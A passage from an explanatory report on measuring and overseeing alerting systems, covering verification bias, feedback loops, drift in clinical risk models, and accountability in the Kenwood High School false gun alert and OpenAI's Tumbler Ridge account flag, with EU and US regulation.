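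None of these methods shows whether people end up safer. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) recommends randomised trials that count alerts and compare how often the bad outcome occurs with and without the system. Such trials test the model, the display and the staff together, but they must be very large when events are rare. If an event affects 1% of patients and the system prevents 30% of these events, a trial needs about 15,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the event affects one patient in 10,000, each group needs about 1.5 million. Randomising whole wards instead of patients raises these numbers further. For the rarest events, a more practical test is to stage an event and time the staff's response. It is preferable not to tell them when it will happen, since people who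 expect a drill are likely to respond faster.

Organisations can also limit what they claim at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. Flight tests before certification might include about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. The tests can't support a claim about an aircraft type's whole working life, but they can help support one about a small fleet's first six months. Experience from those months then supports a claim about a larger fleet. A hospital could start with one ward and keep all its existing checks, so that staff may still catch events the system misses. It should reduce those checks only when enough events have accumulated to justify it.

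### When staff check only the flagged cases

Once a system is in use, staff investigate its alerts but rarely check the other cases. If they never look for missed events, the system will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. This is an example of verification bias, which is common in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies.

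Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied people are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan's sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

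The correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few missed cases.

Random checks of unflagged cases have the same weakness. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 cases caught 90 of 100 events, leaving ten among the 9,415 unflagged cases. If staff check 500 of these cases at random, there is a 58% chance that they find no missed events. If they find one, they will estimate that there are about 19 in total and that the sensitivity is 83%, when it is actually 90%.

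Staff can improve the estimate by checking more of the cases just below the threshold. Suppose eight of the ten missed events are among the 1,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores. If staff check 400 of those 1,000, they should find about three missed events, each of which represents 2.5 missed events in that group. They should spend the other 100 checks on the remaining 8,415 cases, in case the system gives some real events very low scores. Even if those 100 checks find nothing, there could still be up to about 250 missed events among the 8,415 cases, by the rule of three.

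Where possible, it is better to start from a list of events compiled independently of the alerts, such as all deaths and transfers to intensive care, or all frauds that customers report. Staff can then check whether the system alerted in time. Random checks are most useful for events that might otherwise go undetected.

RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026) recommends giving these checks to someone who doesn't work on the live alerts, because operators under time pressure tend to defer to the system. It also recommends tracking how often people verify the system's confident decisions. If that rate falls towards zero, the system may have improved, or people may simply have stopped checking. The article is a practitioner's opinion and tests neither recommendation, but both are easy to try.

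### When an alert prevents the event it predicted

Some successful alerts are counted as false because staff prevented the event. In the invented example below, a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. It misses another ten who deteriorate.

| | Nobody responds | Treatment prevents half of the flagged events | Treatment prevents 80% of the flagged events |
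|---|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Events among other patients | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total events | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Apparent PPV | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 44% |

The model is equally good in all three columns, and patients do best in the last one, where its accuracy looks worst. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. Retraining the model on these records could make it worse, because it might learn that patients with the warning signs rarely deteriorate, and so stop alerting staff about them.

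A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a group of patients a 9% chance of survival, so doctors don't offer them an artificial lung. The patients die, and a retrained model puts the next group's chance at zero. Alerts that lead to conversations about palliative care could have a similar effect. If staff withhold treatment because of an alert, the patient's death isn't good evidence that the alert was right.

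Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials in which some hospital units receive the model's alerts and others don't. If the model runs silently in the units without alerts, researchers can measure its accuracy there without the alerts affecting outcomes. They can also compare the total number of events in the two groups, which is what matters to patients.

A hospital that can't run a trial should at least record how staff respond to each alert. If apparent PPV falls while staff are treating more flagged patients, the alerts may be helping to prevent events. If it falls with no change in treatment, it is more likely that the model has become less accurate or the patients have changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that accuracy figures are biased unless they account for treatment prompted by the predictions. Statistical adjustments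 can help, but they depend on records of why some patients were treated and others weren't.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often because the people or data it monitors have changed. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration introduced in January 2019 to estimate the risk that a patient will die or go to hospital within 90 days. They applied the same formula to more than five million patients a year and counted the top 10% as high risk.

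| Date of scores | Patients who died or went to hospital | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

The score gave about 18,000 more false positives in the last year than in the first, but most of the fall in PPV came from the lower base rate. If sensitivity and the false alarm rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, the drop in events alone would have reduced PPV to about 15%. Because the threshold always selected the top 10%, it flagged almost as many people when fewer of them were going to have an event. The pandemic may also have kept some sick people out of hospital, so recorded events may have fallen more than the need for care.

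These changes were clear because Kolla and colleagues had more than 150,000 events a year. A site with ten events a year could not detect even a large fall in sensitivity. If sensitivity dropped from 80% to 60%, the system would catch about six of the ten events instead of eight, but a system still at 80% would catch six or fewer in about 12% of years. Small sites therefore have to watch for signs that appear sooner, such as changes in the input data or the number of alerts.

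Counting alerts can reveal a change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. A jump in alerts is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model or the patients have changed.

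A check for drift needs its own threshold. Suppose a system sends an average of 20 alerts a week, with only chance variation. If staff investigate every week with fewer than 12 or more than 28 alerts, they will have about three false alarms a year. Limits of 7 and 33 would cut that to about one every six years, but staff would take longer to notice a moderate change.

Organisations should also decide in advance what they will do when performance changes. *AEGIS*, a scheme for overseeing medical AI that changes after release, includes such rules. In its sepsis test, it rejects an updated model if sensitivity on a fixed set of patients is below 65%, and sends it to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 66%. Most hospitals couldn't measure such a small difference on new patients, because estimating sensitivity to within one percentage point would take about 8,700 events. The limits make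 more sense for comparing two versions of a model on the same patients. A fixed set can't show that the hospital's patients have changed, but AEGIS measures drift separately and raises an alarm if it is severe.

Drift isn't inevitable. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports stable performance in live use through September 2025, although the data for the last months came from an informal extension of the study. There is little evidence about how hospitals handle drift when it occurs, and the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies of how organisations actually monitor, change and retire their models.

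### Which figures to report

The table shows what a site with ten events a year might publish. All the numbers are invented.

| Figure | Result for the year | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 10 known events (95% interval 26% to 88%) | How staff looked for missed events |
| PPV | 6 of 38 checked alerts (16%) | Whether repeated alerts about one patient count once or separately |
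| Alerts per operator per shift | 0.04 on average, 3 on the busiest shift | Alerts from other systems that the same person handles |
| Lead time | Median 5 hours, shortest 30 minutes | How many alerts left enough time to act |
| Time to response | Median 9 minutes, longest 70 minutes | How many alerts nobody answered |
| Share of alerts checked | 38 of 40 | How many unflagged cases staff also checked, and how they chose them |
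| Hours out of service | 30 of 8,760, longest outage 11 hours | Events that happened during outages |

An event that happens during an outage should count as a miss, because nobody received an alert. Sites should also publish the number of cases behind every percentage, so that other sites can pool the results and readers can see how uncertain each percentage is.

An improvement in one figure can hide a decline in another. Suppose the six correct alerts came 0.5, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 hours before the events, for a median lead time of 5 hours. If the system then stopped detecting the three events with the shortest warnings, its median lead time would rise to 9 hours, but its sensitivity would fall from 60% to 30%.

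## Who is answerable when an alert is missed, ignored or wrongly acted on?

Published figures on a system's average performance don't determine who should answer for a particular alert that ended in harm. Several people have usually handled such an alert, and each can point to someone else who might have prevented the harm.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a bag of crisps, and Omnilert's camera software flagged him as possibly carrying a gun.

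Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The software issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at the students and handcuffed Allen, but found only a crisp packet.

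Under the district's protocol, only its safety department could validate an alert and call the police. Principals received copies for awareness. But The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer. The spokesperson later said that administrators should work directly with central security staff. The spokesperson got the rule wrong days after the alert, so a principal could easily get it wrong while looking at a picture of a possible gunman.

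Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner, it found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a text message, followed its link to a video and zoomed in on the student's hand. The inspector general thought someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal reported trying to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

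The inspector general was told that administrators had in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't confirm it because nobody provided attendance logs.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks for objects and doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors about one group, for instance if its training images showed fewer people from that group. A proper test would compare false alerts per hour on camera across racial groups. Even that test wouldn't show whether people treated the alert differently because the students were Black.

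### Thousands of alerts, few calls to the police

The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required it to call the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives. That goes further than the finding the Banner reports, because a correct alert, such as one about a police officer's holstered pistol, might not require a call.

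The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If so, each of the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's count produces only about one every two years on average, but the safety staff still have false alerts to clear every day.

Sending each alert to so many people also increases the risk that someone will miss a cancellation and call the police. Suppose 12 people besides the three reviewers receive every alert. At 12 alerts a day, they have more than 50,000 chances a year to make this mistake. If they made it once in 10,000 times, armed officers would come to a school about five times a year because of a cancelled alert.

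The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. If the district shortens the list of recipients, however, fewer people could notice if reviewers cancelled an alert about a real gun. The district's update tells administrators with concerns to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools directly. That seems a better safeguard, since it lets a principal challenge a cancellation without sending anyone armed.

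The AI Incident Database lists another reported false gun alert from Omnilert, in November 2025 at Parkville High School, where staff moved students to another location.

### Which links failed

| Link | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software took an object in a student's hand for a possible gun | Omnilert |
| Company's check | Omnilert's staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it | Omnilert |
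| District's check | Three reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes | District and police |
| Cancellation | The principal did not notice the message | District, which chose who received alerts |
| Principal's report | The principal told the resource officer about an alert that was no longer active | Principal and district |
| Call to the precinct | The resource officer passed on the report | Police |
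| Approach | Officers confronted the students with guns drawn | Police |

The district's check is the only step that clearly worked. Afterwards, the principal, the resource officer and the precinct could each have asked whether anyone had reviewed the alert. The police had the least excuse for not knowing, because one of their sergeants had helped cancel the alert and ten of their staff had received it.

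The message also became more alarming as it was passed on. The officers who drove to Kenwood heard only that there was a suspicious person with a weapon. If 1% of alerts involve a real threat, and reviewers wrongly cancel one real threat in 20, a cancelled alert has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

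If any one of three people would have prevented the search by making a phone call, each of them is answerable for not making it, and the others' failures don't reduce that responsibility. Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% would therefore be a mistake.

### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers. Their claims include false arrest and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the claims.

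In IBTimes UK's account, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, and that the officer forwarded it to the police. According to WMAR-2 News, the suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

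The confidence figure may measure how closely the object resembles a gun. If the figure is correct and typical, it can't be the probability that an alert needs the police, because fewer than 1% of alerts do. But anyone who saw "90%" beside a picture of a student would probably read it as the chance that he was armed.

The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district and the inspector general say the principal didn't know about it. A person who knowingly overrides three reviewers should have to defend that decision. If the principal missed a text message, whoever relied on text messages is partly at fault. The order of events is also disputed, as CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, while the district's timeline and the complaint both put it before.

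The district and the police declined to comment on the suit. In 2025 the superintendent had said the program did what it was supposed to do, and the police had said officers responded proportionately to the information they had. Omnilert apologised to the students for what they went through. It said its system sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

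Omnilert's explanation is a reasonable defence of a low alert threshold, but only if the later checks work. Its software did miss the gun at Antioch High School. Since other people suffer the consequences of false alarms, the company should at least make the cancellation of an alert impossible to overlook.

### A flag that stayed inside the company

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at the family home and six at a school. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's efforts to detect abuse had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the case did not meet its standard, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.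 It banned the account instead. It contacted the police only after the attack.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The detector had worked and people had reviewed what it found, but OpenAI decided not to pass the warning on.

Who made that decision is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Later in September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). These claims are also unproven.

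There is a serious argument against reporting such cases readily. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress of involving police unnecessarily, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. In Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026), a spokesperson warns of unintended consequences from "overly broad referrals to law enforcement". The Kenwood case shows what one such consequence can look like. People who write violent fiction or ask a chatbot for help with violent thoughts might also stop if they expected a visit from the police.

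Whether a company should report an account to the police depends on the chance of an attack, how much worse a missed attack is than a needless police visit, and how often a visit would prevent an attack. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and two belong to future attackers. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. The average chance across these accounts is only 0.02%, so the company shouldn't report them all. But if reviewers can pick out 200 accounts that include one of the two attackers, the chance in that group is 0.5%, and the company should report those. If a visit would prevent only one attack in five, the threshold rises to about 0.5%, and the expected benefit and harm of reporting that group are about equal.

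All the numbers in this example are invented, but they suggest that a "credible and imminent" standard is stricter than it sounds. Of the 200 people, 199 would never attack anyone, so few reviewers would call any single case credible and imminent. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, but it is odd for an early warning, because a threat that is months away leaves more time to send someone other than an armed officer.

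The police already knew the attacker, having visited the home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed firearms. This makes it less certain that a call from OpenAI would have changed anything. But before the attack, nobody had both the police's knowledge of the guns and OpenAI's knowledge of the chats. When the recipient of a warning holds separate evidence, the sender has good reason to report at a lower level of certainty.

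Knowing about the attack also makes the flag look clearer than it could have looked in June 2025. A fair investigation would examine what the reviewers knew then, how many similar accounts they saw, and whether the people who set the standard had recorded a reason for it.

### How much does the person contribute?

Calling a nurse responsible can mean that the nurse has a duty to answer an alert, caused an outcome, is legally liable for it, or deserves moral blame for it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure causal responsibility, meaning how much of a decision comes from the person and how much from the system.

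Let X be the person's action and Y the system's output. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A choice that could equally go either way has an entropy of 1, and a choice that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's responsibility is the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once the system's output is known:

Responsibility = H(X given Y) / H(X)

Suppose a system alerts in half of all cases, and an operator acts on 90% of alerts and 10% of silences. The operator then acts in half of all cases, so the uncertainty about the action, H(X), is 1 bit. Someone who knows what the system indicated can predict the action 90% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The operator's responsibility is the ratio of the second figure to the first, or 47%. It would be 0% for an operator who always did what the system indicated and 100% for one who ignored it.

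To test the measure, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play quality inspectors. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether a product was defective, helped by a red or green light from a classification system. Forty per cent of the products were defective, and students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective product as for rejecting a sound one. Half of the students saw lengths that were easy to tell apart, and half saw lengths that overlapped heavily. Every student used two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one 69%. The predicted figures below assume that students combined both sources of information perfectly.

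| Student's own ability | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

In the second row, the students should have left almost all of the decision to the system, but they kept nearly half of it for themselves. Their combined performance corresponds to being right about 84% of the time, so they would have scored better by always following the light.

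An organisation gains little, and may lose accuracy, by giving the final say to a person who can add little information. That person is still formally in charge. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human contributes meaningfully.

The measure is a limited guide to blame. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, because those decisions would not depend on the system. The measure also describes an average over many decisions, while an investigation usually concerns one. The students judged rectangles for points and did not have to answer to patients or colleagues.

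Even so, the measure helps separate the roles at Kenwood. Every case the district's reviewers saw came with a software alert, so the alert alone could not determine what they did. The reviewers supplied nearly all the information that distinguished one case from another. The officers who responded had almost no independent evidence about whether to go, but they controlled how they approached four teenagers and are answerable for that, whatever the software got wrong.

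### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to handle a situation they did not understand.

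The principal at Kenwood could easily end up in this position. The company and the superintendent both said that the system had worked as designed, so the obvious person to blame is the one who misread the situation. Some blame is fair, because the principal, unlike a pilot with seconds to react, had more than ten minutes and could have waited to reach the safety department. But the principal had no power to change what the district had sent, which was an alarming picture with no decision for the principal to make about it, and a cancellation that was easy to miss.

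Elish's argument still allows for useful human checks. At Kenwood, three reviewers overruled both the software and the company's own staff within two minutes. They had time to look, a picture and a video to judge from, and the authority to cancel. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an overseer must be able to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Otherwise, they warn, an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

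By this standard, a nurse who had ten minutes, the patient's readings and the authority to call a doctor can fairly be asked why nothing happened. If the same nurse was alone with 30 patients and got a page that read only "high risk", the people who designed the job are mainly answerable.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors performance over a longer period and changes the system. A principal can provide real-time oversight at most. Only the district, working with Omnilert, could notice that the safety department was cancelling thousands of alerts and ask what would happen when somebody missed a cancellation.

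### What European and American law require

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. A district that couldn't show who had attended its training would find it hard to prove that it had met such a duty.

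Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

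The Act also doesn't clearly cover every alerting agent. Its list includes systems that triage emergency patients or dispatch emergency services. A camera system that only looks for guns and leaves staff to decide how to respond may fall outside the list, although its errors can bring armed police to a school.

In the United States, the main question for a hospital alert is whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram.

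The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in its guidance on clinical decision support software that people making time-critical decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review. The FDA kept this position when it revised the guidance in January 2026, though it relaxed its approach to some other software. An alert that calls staff to a patient with a life-threatening condition is therefore generally a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence about it before it is sold.

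As in the reply to Elish, the FDA counts a clinician's check as a safeguard only if the clinician has time to make it. But device rules mostly concern the product, so they don't ensure that a particular hospital has anyone free to answer the page.

### Records that let an investigator reconstruct an alert

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the system detect? | The original images or readings, the score, the threshold and the software version |
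| Who knew, and when? | The text of every message, with the times it was sent, delivered and opened |
| Who decided, and why? | The name, decision and reason, including for cancellations and decisions not to report |
| What did the responders learn? | Recordings of calls, the dispatch log and any forwarded images |
| What could people reasonably have done? | Training attendance, staffing and other alerts open at the time |
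| Who made the rules? | A dated record of who chose the threshold and the recipients, and how many false alarms they expected |

Such records could help settle several of the disputes about Kenwood. Omnilert blamed the alert on the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general blamed the position and movement of his hand, and Allen said that the picture police showed him looked like a bag of crisps. An investigator with the original video could digitally remove the bag, run the video through the same version of the software and see whether the alert still appeared. A log of when the principal's phone displayed the cancellation would help to show whether anyone overrode that cancellation.

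The organisations' clocks also have to agree. The principal contacted the resource officer at 7:17, according to the district's timeline, and police dispatched officers at 7:21, according to the complaint. If one organisation's clock was three minutes off, that four-minute gap could have been one minute or seven, which changes how much time anyone had to check.

A missed event is harder to reconstruct because there is no alert to start from. The system therefore has to save scores even when it sends no alert, along with the age of the data behind each score. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether a patient's score was just below the threshold, whether silencing blocked a page, or whether the system never received the readings.

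Keeping logs for six months would not have been enough in either case described here. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, and the Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the search. Keeping everything for years would also cause harm, because the records include video of children, patients' data and private conversations. An organisation could delete most routine records on schedule but keep the full record, with restricted access, whenever an alert leads to force, injury or a complaint, or whenever staff seriously consider a warning and decide not to send it.
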